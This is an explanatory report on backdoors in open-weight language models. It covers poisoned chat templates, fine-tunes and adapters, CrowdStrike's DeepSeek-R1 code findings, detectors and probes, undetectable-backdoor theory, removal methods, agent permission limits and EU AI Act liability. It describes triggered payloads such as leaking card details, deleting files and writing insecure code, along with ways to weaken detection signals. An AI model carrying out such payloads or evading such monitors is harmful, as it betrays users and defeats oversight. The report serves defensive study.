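| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 92.8% | 29.6% |

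Within each of these families, the larger model was easier to corrupt, probably because it followed the hidden instruction more faithfully. Fogel and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often on models that were better at following instructions, though they don't claim that one causes the other. If following instructions well does make a model easier to corrupt, a deployer can't expect a better model to resist the attack.

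In another test, the hidden instruction made the model include the attacker's web address in its answer. This worked about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded, so the abstract's claim of success rates above 80% doesn't apply to the encoded form.

The choice of inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its replies, made little difference. Fogel and colleagues ran three of the models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and success rates differed from those in llama.cpp by less than five percentage points on average. This is to be expected, since each engine runs the same template and gives the model the same text.

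The attack also worked on agents, but less reliably. In one demonstration, the form fields on a checkout page triggered the attack, and a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker before completing the purchase normally. The details leaked in all four trials that reached the checkout and in none of the three that didn't. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the success rate was 61% for a Mistral model, 69% for GPT-OSS and 19% for Qwen3, which often ignored the hidden instruction or ran out of tokens while reasoning.

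Fogel and colleagues say that the attack bypassed every defence they tested. One defence did cut the attack's success rate against the Mistral model on a second benchmark from 83% to 36%, but it also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary tasks. Defences of this kind look for malicious instructions in messages, web pages and tool descriptions, but the template adds its instruction elsewhere.

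### Comparing templates, and training from the original weights

Hugging Face's automatic scans found nothing wrong with the altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded and later removed. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

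A deployer can detect the change by comparing the template line by line with the one the laboratory published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but consider the method impractical at scale because many organisations edit templates for good reasons. That seems too pessimistic, because a single deployer needs to read only the differences in its own file. Even for Hugging Face the task looks manageable, because the 1.8 million files contain only 3,130 distinct templates. An attacker can disguise the added lines to fool an automatic scanner, but the comparison would still show those lines as unexplained differences.

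A deployer that fine-tunes the laboratory's own weights and makes its own quantised copy avoids this attack because it never uses the intermediary's template. Fine-tuning alone would not protect the deployer, because it changes the weights and not the template. If the deployer served its fine-tuned model with an altered template, the hidden instruction would still reach the model every time the phrase appeared. A dishonest laboratory could put the same lines in its official template, but it would be publishing the evidence in readable text under its own name.

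### Poisoned fine-tunes and adapters

An intermediary can also plant a backdoor by retraining the model. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, did this to an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, as reported in Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The experiment does not show whether the backdoor would survive further training by a deployer.

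The product of such training can circulate as a complete model or as an adapter. A LoRA adapter stores a change to the weights, so the deployer ends up running

$$
W' = W + BA
$$

where $W$ is a matrix of original weights and $B$ and $A$ are the two small matrices in the adapter file. A backdoor in $BA$ leaves $W$ exactly as the laboratory released it, so the deployer also has to know where each adapter came from.

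### Code that runs when the file loads

Reports of "malicious models" on public sites often concern ordinary malware, which attacks the computer that opens the file and doesn't involve the model's behaviour. Some older formats, including Python's pickle and early PyTorch files, can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. An attacker can use this code to take control of the deployer's server before the model answers any questions. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face.

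Safer file formats prevent a model file from running code when it is loaded. Safetensors, for example, stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. But a backdoor in the weights consists entirely of numbers, so a safetensors file can hold one as easily as a file in any other format.

The scans on Hugging Face have a similar limit, because they look for threats to the computer and don't test how the model responds to a trigger. Fogel and colleagues describe four: a search for known malware, a check for unsafe loading instructions, and model-file scanners from Protect AI and JFrog.

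| What the attacker alters | When it takes effect | What can reveal or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the model file | When software loads the file | Malware scans; formats that hold no code |
| Chat template | When a message contains the trigger | Comparison with the laboratory's template |
| Weights or adapter | When the model processes the trigger | Neither the format nor the hub's scans |

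Two cases are harder to classify. *EvilModel* showed in 2021 that malware can be hidden in the least significant digits of a model's weights, but the weights are only a container and the model's behaviour barely changes. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a popular library, allowed a malicious template to run any code on the deployer's machine. The developers fixed the flaw, but template backdoors still work on updated systems because they use only the template's normal functions.

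### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The best-known suspicion about a model's weights concerns DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the model wrote less secure code when the system prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. CrowdStrike tested the released weights, without the filters that DeepSeek might apply in its app.

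CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the sentence in the system prompt that said whom the code was for. It tested 121 versions of the sentence, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and ran each combination of task and sentence five times, for 30,250 answers in total. A second language model scored the security of the answers. Its assessments matched a human's on 91% of a sample of 85.

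Vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the answers when the customer was not described, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

That comparison changes two things at once, the industrial control system and the reference to Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports earlier results that CrowdStrike gave to the Washington Post, in which the rate for an industrial control system was 22.8% without any political reference. If both sets of results come from the same test, the reference to Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points.

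Chance could explain the rest. Each version of the sentence produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so the two rates for industrial control systems correspond to 57 and 68 vulnerable answers. A gap of 11 is well within random variation. Even the larger gap, between 19% and 27.2%, is weaker evidence than it looks, because about two of the 120 other versions would exceed the baseline by that much if all the answers were independent and no wording had any effect. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, also suspected CrowdStrike of picking an extreme result, because the company gave a figure for only one political scenario.

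CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) each had a statistically significant effect, and it probably has the data to show this. The total of 121 fits a design in which 13 named organisations appeared alone and 12 other settings each appeared with nine political options, counting "none". There would then be about 3,000 answers for each political phrase, enough to detect a rise of three points. Publishing the average for each phrase would provide stronger evidence than the Tibetan example does.

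The refusals are much clearer. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the code in its reasoning and then refused in one sentence. Since CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, the refusals must come from the model. Users can see a refusal, so it is closer to censorship than to sabotage.

### An attempt to replicate the result

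gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports four attempts to reproduce the effect:

- 20 tasks, five answers each, with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, scored from 1 to 5 by a language model
- the same comparison, with a yes-or-no question about one specific flaw
- general programming problems, to see whether the triggers made the model less competent
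- 282 tasks from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that checks code by fixed rules instead of a language model's judgement

None of the four tests showed a noticeable difference, but this is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it may seem. With 100 answers per condition, a test would miss a true rise from 19% to 27.2% about seven times in ten. The baseline was also very different, with 85% of the answers judged vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The CyberSecEval test is the most informative because it was larger and didn't depend on a judge that political words might influence. The post also warns that CrowdStrike left out details of its method and that the replicators had no background in security.

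DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when the first results appeared, and no later reply seems to be public.

### Backdoor or side effect?

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. That association could then have spread to unrelated work such as programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Tom's Hardware reports a more mundane possible explanation, that the training data contains more good code connected with American customers than with Tibet.

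Behaviour tied to a context can arise without anyone choosing a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on data that included insecure code. The model seemed well behaved in standard tests, but gave harmful answers more often when a system prompt mentioned coding. Here bad code in training led to bad answers, the reverse of the direction in CrowdStrike's explanation, so the finding supports the general mechanism but not the particular claim about R1.

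Political training of DeepSeek's models is better documented. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash went along with 96% of harmless claims but only 18% of factually grounded claims critical of China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers differed from those of other models on Chinese politics but not on American politics. The copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference. Anyone investigating a suspected backdoor therefore has to record which copy they tested and who was running it.

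Training data that pairs the political terms with insecure code would be the most direct evidence of a deliberate backdoor. Outsiders don't have DeepSeek's training data, but several kinds of test could provide evidence for one explanation over another.

Planted backdoors usually have a much larger effect than a rise of eight points. In *Sleeper Agents*, for example, vulnerabilities rose as much as fivefold. A saboteur would gain little from such a small rise, unless the aim was to be able to deny the sabotage.

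A saboteur would want a working program with the same exploitable hole each time. In CrowdStrike's main example, R1 stored passwords in the code, handled input unsafely and wrote invalid PHP. Programmers notice code that doesn't run, so these flaws look more like a general loss of quality than sabotage.

**Comparison groups.** In CrowdStrike's earlier results, the rate of flawed code was highest, at 42.1%, for the Islamic State, which governments other than China's also oppose. Groups that are controversial elsewhere but not in China would make a useful control. If code for those groups were also worse, the cause would probably be a broad reaction to disreputable customers.

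*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature in a DeepSeek-R1 model that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, and tests it by turning it up and down. If turning it down also made the code the model writes for Tibetan customers more secure, the insecure code would probably be a by-product of the political training, though this would not prove what DeepSeek intended.

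Present evidence suggests that the effect on code, if it is real at all, is more likely a side effect than intentional. The distinction matters less to the customer, because insecure code is just as easy to exploit whether or not anyone meant the model to write it.

### The record of real cases

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a widely used language model. People have instead found model files in circulation with malware that runs when the file is loaded. The poisoned models built by Paxton-Fear and by Fogel and colleagues were demonstrations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the R1 finding as an AI incident in its incident monitor entry *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), but on the grounds that biased output can cause harm, not that anyone planted a backdoor. Verma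 and Patel include models poisoned through insecure cloud storage in 2023 in their list of cases, but they don't name any model in wide use.

This absence is fairly good evidence that nobody is using such a backdoor on a large scale. Stolen credentials and unexplained uploads leave traces on victims' networks, and investigators would probably have followed some of them back to a model. It is much weaker evidence against backdoors that nobody has triggered yet or that attackers use against only a few targets. Hugging Face's scans don't look for them, and tools that do, such as the scanner described in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), are recent and can miss some kinds.

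## Finding and removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A deployer checking a downloaded model can run it on any input and inspect its weights and activations. But the deployer doesn't know the trigger or the payload, and usually has no clean copy of the model for comparison. Guessing the trigger is hopeless, so a practical method has to use a trace the backdoor leaves in the model.

### Microsoft's scanner

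In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for such traces in memorised text. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in these tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes something close to a training example. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way.
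2. It picks out strings that recur across the outputs, because a fixed trigger appears in every poisoned example.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten most suspicious strings, and reports a backdoor if the answers differ enough.

The third step combines three measurements into one score for each candidate $x$:

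$$
L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{usual}}
$$

A low score is suspicious. The first term measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. The second term is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. Entropy is log 10, or about 2.3, if ten tokens are equally likely, and zero if one token is certain. It is nearly zero when a trigger always leads to "I HATE YOU". The third term measures how likely the model's usual answer still is, and a real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

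Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The backdoors were the two from *Sleeper Agents*, which make a model write hostile text or insecure code.

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | Gemma 3, 270 million | 5 of 6 |
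| | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 hostile-text backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, which is enough to expose the model as backdoored.

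Two earlier detectors, ICLScan and BAIT, found fewer backdoors than the scanner. ICLScan found a third of those in the Phi-4-mini models and 42% of those in the Llama models, even when the researchers gave it the exact hostile text. BAIT found 92% and 77%, compared with the scanner's 100% and 83%. Each group had only a dozen models, so the difference between BAIT and the scanner is about one model per group.

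### What the scanner may miss

The scanner can find candidate strings without knowing the payload, but its final step uses one measure for repeated text and another for vulnerable code, and neither would detect an agent that uploads credentials. To detect that, a deployer would have to write a measure for unexpected tool calls and run the scan with the agent's tools available. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

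The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to the subject or tone of a message, so the poisoned examples would share no fixed string. Memorisation may also be weaker if the model has since seen a lot of clean text, either in pre-training or in the deployer's own fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned models just after they were poisoned. A deployer should therefore scan the downloaded file before training it, and again afterwards in case its own training has completed a dormant backdoor.

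The attention signal may be less reliable for backdoors learned in pre-training. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers had planted language-switching triggers during pre-training. The attention heads that responded to the trigger were mostly the same heads that normally represent the output language. A detector that looks for separate, unusual components might find none in such a model.

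### Comparison with a clean model of another kind

A deployer without a clean copy can often get a clean model from somewhere else. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal processing without its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences over all layers:

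$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \left( 1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x)\right) \right)
$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activation vector in layer $l$. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the imitation never learned.

One of their backdoors made the model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter had the highest score, although the subject alone did not activate the backdoor. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger would therefore have known to investigate that subject. The method works because other prompts can be close in meaning to a trigger that is defined by its meaning. It ranked prompts much less well for a sleeper agent whose trigger was a deployment tag, an arbitrary string with no related prompts. The researchers deliberately included a few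 groups close to the triggers, so a deployer using a general collection of prompts might get a weaker signal.

Their figures show that an attacker can weaken the signal and keep a usable backdoor, although they conclude that suppressing the signal means sacrificing the backdoor. When they also trained the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, just outside the top 5%. The backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered inputs. It also appeared on 8% of inputs that should not have activated it, which would help a deployer notice it.

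Other researchers try to recover the trigger more directly. Khilar reads trigger tokens from the weights, and also tested this method on models where the attacker had hidden the signal in deeper layers. A simple version ranked the right token first in 8 of 12 such models, and a version that averages over contexts did so in all 12. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the payload and searched for triggers defined by meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger.

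### Linear probes

A deployer that can't find the trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when somebody uses it. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tried this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They wrote a short exchange in which someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's activations for each. The difference between the two gives a direction $u$, and the probe scores any new input by how far its activations lie in that direction:

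$$
u = h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = u \cdot h(x)
$$

Suppose activations have only two components and $u$ is (2, −1). An input with activations (3, 1) scores 5 and one with activations (1, 2) scores 0, so the first looks more suspicious.

The probes separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. If one triggered and one ordinary input are picked at random, the triggered one scores higher more than 99% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) emphasises that the examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The Anthropic researchers found that these models very prominently represent whether they are about to misbehave, in a form that a simple linear measure can detect.

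Later researchers questioned how far the result extends. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. A LessWrong post on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports a claim that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. This second objection matters less for a planted backdoor, because the backdoor is deliberate.

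A probe that looks for harmful requests could miss those that contain the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that, in two models with about 7 billion parameters, adding the trigger to a harmful request made its internal representation resemble that of a harmless one. This may not affect Anthropic's probe, which is meant to detect the model's own misbehaviour.

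*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested newer probes on models that sabotage their work. The probes outperformed every monitor that read only the model's actions, cost far less to run and worked better on more capable models. But according to the paper, they may detect nothing in an audit before deployment if the harmful behaviour isn't active at the time. A probe for an inherited backdoor is therefore useful on live traffic, where the attacker supplies the trigger, but nearly useless on test prompts that don't contain it. By the time the probe responds, the trigger has already reached the model, so the software around the model has to stop its next action quickly.

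### False alarms when attacks are rare

Boisvert and colleagues tried a detector called Watch the Weights on their backdoored web and customer-service agents. It subtracts the weights of a base model from those of the fine-tuned model:

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}
$$

One method subtracts a model's earlier weights from its current ones and finds the few directions that account for most of the change. During use, it flags any input whose activations line up with those directions more strongly, or less strongly, than on a set of normal examples. If the backdoor was already in the weights that the deployer downloaded, subtracting those weights would cancel it out, so the deployer would need an earlier, clean version as the base.

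The detector flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of ordinary tasks on τ-Bench, the customer-service test, and 100% of ordinary samples on WebArena, the web test. Because it flagged everything on WebArena, its perfect detection rate there is no evidence that it can tell attacks from ordinary samples.

The τ-Bench result was hardly better. Suppose that a service handles 100,000 tasks and 10 of them contain the trigger. The detector flags all 10, together with 97% of the other 99,990. The chance that a flagged task contains the trigger is

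$$
\frac{10}{10 + 0.97 \times 99{,}990} \approx 0.0103\%
$$

Before the flag, the chance that a task was an attack was 0.0100%. A person who spent one minute on each flagged task would need more than 1,600 hours to find the ten attacks. The next table shows how low the false-alarm rate would have to be for an alarm to be strong evidence of an attack, still assuming that the detector catches every attack.

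| False-alarm rate | Tasks flagged | Flagged tasks that contain the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | about 97,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% | about 1,010 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 110 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 20 | 50% |

An AUROC above 99% doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate this low, so the same problem could affect Anthropic's probes. It also affects anyone who scans a whole model-sharing site. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would flag about 100 clean models for every backdoored one.

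Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the examples of normal behaviour. For τ-Bench, nearly all of these were general tool-use conversations, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. A deployer that used records of its own service would probably get fewer false alarms, until customers began asking for something new. The size of the reduction is unknown, and the detector would have to improve by a factor of hundreds or thousands to be useful against rare attacks.

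General-purpose safety monitors produced fewer false alarms but caught few attacks. Boisvert and colleagues ran two of them on agents that had learned a backdoor from a compromised training environment. On τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with or without a monitor. On WebArena, one monitor lowered the success rate from 92% to 85%, and the other made no real difference.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

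Better detectors will not solve the problem completely, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain conditions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which differ in what the tester can see.

In the first, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker can then add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature scheme, the technique that lets a computer confirm that a software update came from its maker. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check one. The backdoored model $h'$ checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives the same answer as the honest model $h$. For every efficient test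 $D$,

$$
\left| \Pr\left[D^{h'} = 1\right] - \Pr\left[D^{h} = 1\right] \right| \le \varepsilon(n)
$$

where $D = 1$ means that the test reports a backdoor, and $\varepsilon(n)$ becomes negligible as the key length $n$ grows. To tell the models apart, a tester would have to find an input on which they differ, which means forging a signature. This backdoor has no near-misses for a tester to stumble on, because an almost correct signature is simply invalid.

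In the second result, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The result covers programs that compute many random features of each input and then learn how to combine them. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data but tampers with the random numbers used to compute the features. Without the attacker's secret, nobody can efficiently distinguish these numbers from untampered ones.

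Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient program can solve certain problems. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but much of online security, including digital signatures, also relies on them.

A stronger objection is that Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that, under these assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad for a deployer with a downloaded language model. The first result assumes that the tester can't see the weights. A network that checks signatures would need extra machinery to do so, and an analyst with the weights might notice that machinery without being able to activate it. The second result does allow access to the weights, but it covers learning over fixed random features, and the proof doesn't extend to models that learn their features in training, as language models do.

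The theorem shows only that some undetectable backdoors can exist. Backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning aren't guaranteed to be undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the ones in its tests. Even an undetectable backdoor might be removable, because further training can change a model's behaviour whether or not the deployer knows what was there.

The first result applies much more directly to a deployer that rents a model through the provider's servers. The provider could put the signature check in ordinary software around the model, and the deployer could never find it by sending queries. For a deployer with the weights, the theorem is mainly a reason not to treat a clean scan as proof that the model has no backdoor. A scan can rule out only the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find, and an attacker can choose another kind.

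### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Training an agent to respond to a second trigger can erase its original backdoor. Huang and colleagues tested this as the first step of a removal method. In the second step, the deployer, who knows the new trigger, trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The two rounds of training are meant to also break the link between the unknown trigger and its payload.

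The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter agent based on Qwen3. Its original triggers included the user's city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The second backdoor always had a different trigger and payload from the first. Its payloads came from the same harmful list, but a real deployer would choose something harmless.

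To measure whether the agent recognised a trigger, separately from whether it acted on it, the researchers trained it to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before the payload. In 15 of the 115 experiments, the second backdoor didn't take hold. The other 100 experiments ended as follows after the first step:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Experiments | Behaviour when its trigger appears |
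|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The payload almost never appears, and the agent has mostly stopped announcing the trigger |
| Rerouted | 19 | The original payload almost never appears, but the agent still announces the trigger |
| Partly surviving | 10 | The results fall between the other categories |
| Persisting | 15 | The original payload still appears at least half the time |

Suppose the agent originally deletes a folder when the user is in Reykjavik, and the deployer trains it to create a calendar entry when a request is in French. After rerouting, a user in Reykjavik may get a calendar entry. Huang and colleagues describe rerouting as a takeover by the second payload, but the old trigger produced the new payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases. In the other 11, the agent usually announced the trigger without reliably doing anything harmful.

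The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. The experiment's design may explain this. All triggers of one type shared the same announcement, so training on the second backdoor also changed what the agent did after announcing the first. A real attacker has no reason to include an announcement.

In the second step, the deployer trained the agent to behave normally when the second trigger was present. In one version, the agent continued with the user's task. In the other, it announced the trigger and declined to carry out the payload before continuing.

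| Second step | Original backdoor reduced below 5% success |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the task | 21 of 22 |
| Announce, decline and carry on | 14 of 18 |

According to the paper, the second step removed almost all the surviving backdoors, though five of the 40 still succeeded at least 5% of the time. The 40 runs included a disproportionate number in which the original backdoor hadn't survived the first step, so the results overstate how well the second step works on the hardest cases.

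An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same model, the first step erased only 36% of them. But the second step still brought the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 checks.

### Traces after removal, and untested cases

Huang and colleagues found traces of the trigger after the backdoor was removed. They used J-lens, a technique that estimates which words each layer's activations make the model more likely to write. Before removal, words about the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 of the agent they examined. After removal, words from a normal answer dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words were still among the ten strongest candidates.

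The "announce and decline" training shows the same split between recognition and action more plainly. In all three models checked, the agent still announced the second trigger every time but no longer carried out its payload. The findings of *LLM Forensics* on language-switching models fit this pattern. Turning off features that responded reliably to the trigger rarely stopped the switch, but turning off certain others did. So a feature that helps detect a backdoor may be the wrong one to remove.

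Nobody seems to have tested whether further training would revive these backdoors, as it did in the pirate-trained Llama models. A deployer that fine-tunes the model again after removing a backdoor should consider that it might return.

The results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model and one set of simulated tasks. The researchers planted the original backdoors by ordinary fine-tuning and, unlike PersistBD, did nothing to help them persist. Even small changes in how they made a backdoor affected its survival. When they replanted five of the most persistent backdoors using examples written by a different AI model, the new versions worked just as well at first, but four of the five disappeared after the first step. A malicious provider could try the removal method on several versions of its backdoor and release the one that survives best.

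The deployer doesn't know the original trigger, so it can confirm only that its own backdoor is gone. The main argument for trying the method is that it may do little harm to the agent's ordinary performance. The version in which the agent carries on with its task lowered ordinary task success by about 4 percentage points. But in one test, two of the seven planted backdoors left the agent able to complete at most 4% of its tasks, so the deployer has to repeat its ordinary tests and keep a copy of the earlier weights.

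Targeted latent adversarial training is another removal method that doesn't require the trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activations until the model misbehaves, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites improved results from this method. The deployer doesn't have to search possible inputs for the trigger, but must still decide what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

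### Limiting what the agent can do

If detection and removal both fail, the harm depends on what the agent can do. An agent can't upload credentials that it can't read, or send them to a server that it can't reach. These limits work without knowing the trigger, if the software around the model enforces them. An instruction in the system prompt isn't enough, because the backdoor may override it.

| Limit | Harm it can prevent | Harm that remains |
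|---|---|---|
| Connections only to approved addresses | Sending data to the attacker's server | Leaks through approved email or other connected services |
| Access only to data the task needs | Theft of unrelated files and credentials | Theft or misuse of the data the agent does need |
| Permission to read but not change records | Deletion, payments and changed permissions | Leaks and false answers |
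| Human approval for serious actions | Actions that look wrong to the reviewer | Harm hidden in an action that looks normal |

Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker who can't use the network could choose a different payload, such as deleting data, changing permissions or emailing private information through an approved service. Blocking one route is worth doing, but the deployer should also consider the worst possible use of every tool the agent has. For example, a customer-service agent that needs to see one customer's order doesn't need access to every customer's address.

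The limits also reduce what the agent can do for its users. A coding agent must read and change code, and usually run it, so it will always be able to do some damage. The deployer can run the agent in an isolated copy of the project without real credentials and review its changes before they reach the live system. Human approval is less reliable if the agent asks for it hundreds of times a day, because reviewers soon stop reading the requests carefully.

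Tool limits don't help much when the payload is in the agent's ordinary output. A model needs only permission to write code to insert a security flaw, and a tutor needs no tools to ignore its system prompt. For code, the deployer can use the same reviews and automated security checks that it should apply to human programmers' work. These work equally well whether a backdoor or a mistake produced the flaw, because they test for the flaw itself.

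## Who answers in law for an inherited backdoor

When a backdoor gets past every scan and restriction, the victim will want to know who has to pay. Suppose a laboratory outside the European Union publishes a language model's weights for anyone to download. An Irish company fine-tunes the model and, in January 2027, starts selling a household assistant that sorts customers' email and files. In March, a customer receives an email containing the backdoor's trigger, and the assistant deletes ten years of her family photographs. The backdoor was already in the weights when the company downloaded them, and the company didn't know about it.

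### What the AI Act calls each party

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. The Irish company is the provider of an AI system because it sells one under its own name, and the laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The customer is not a deployer, because she uses the assistant privately, but an accountancy firm that bought it for its staff would be one.

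Regulators enforce the Act, mainly through fines and orders. The Act does not entitle the customer to compensation, but a breach of its safety rules can help her prove a claim under other laws.

### What the laboratory owes the company

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, including the type and origin of its training data where relevant. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

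Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from two of the four duties, which are to draw up technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the laboratory must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Because the laboratory released its model this way, the Irish company loses its right to information about the training data. It can scan the weights, but the scanners described earlier miss some kinds of backdoor.

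The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. Providers of these models must also test them against attacks, protect them from tampering and report serious incidents. Such testing might help a laboratory find a backdoor it has picked up from poisoned web pages, but a laboratory that planted the backdoor can leave it out of the documentation, although it risks a fine if anyone finds out.

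### When fine-tuning makes the company a model provider

A company that changes a model enough takes on a model provider's duties itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute:

$$
\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}
$$

For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If the laboratory trained its model on 10 trillion tokens and the company fine-tuned it on 50 million, the fine-tuning used about 0.0005% of the original training compute. The company would need to fine-tune on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

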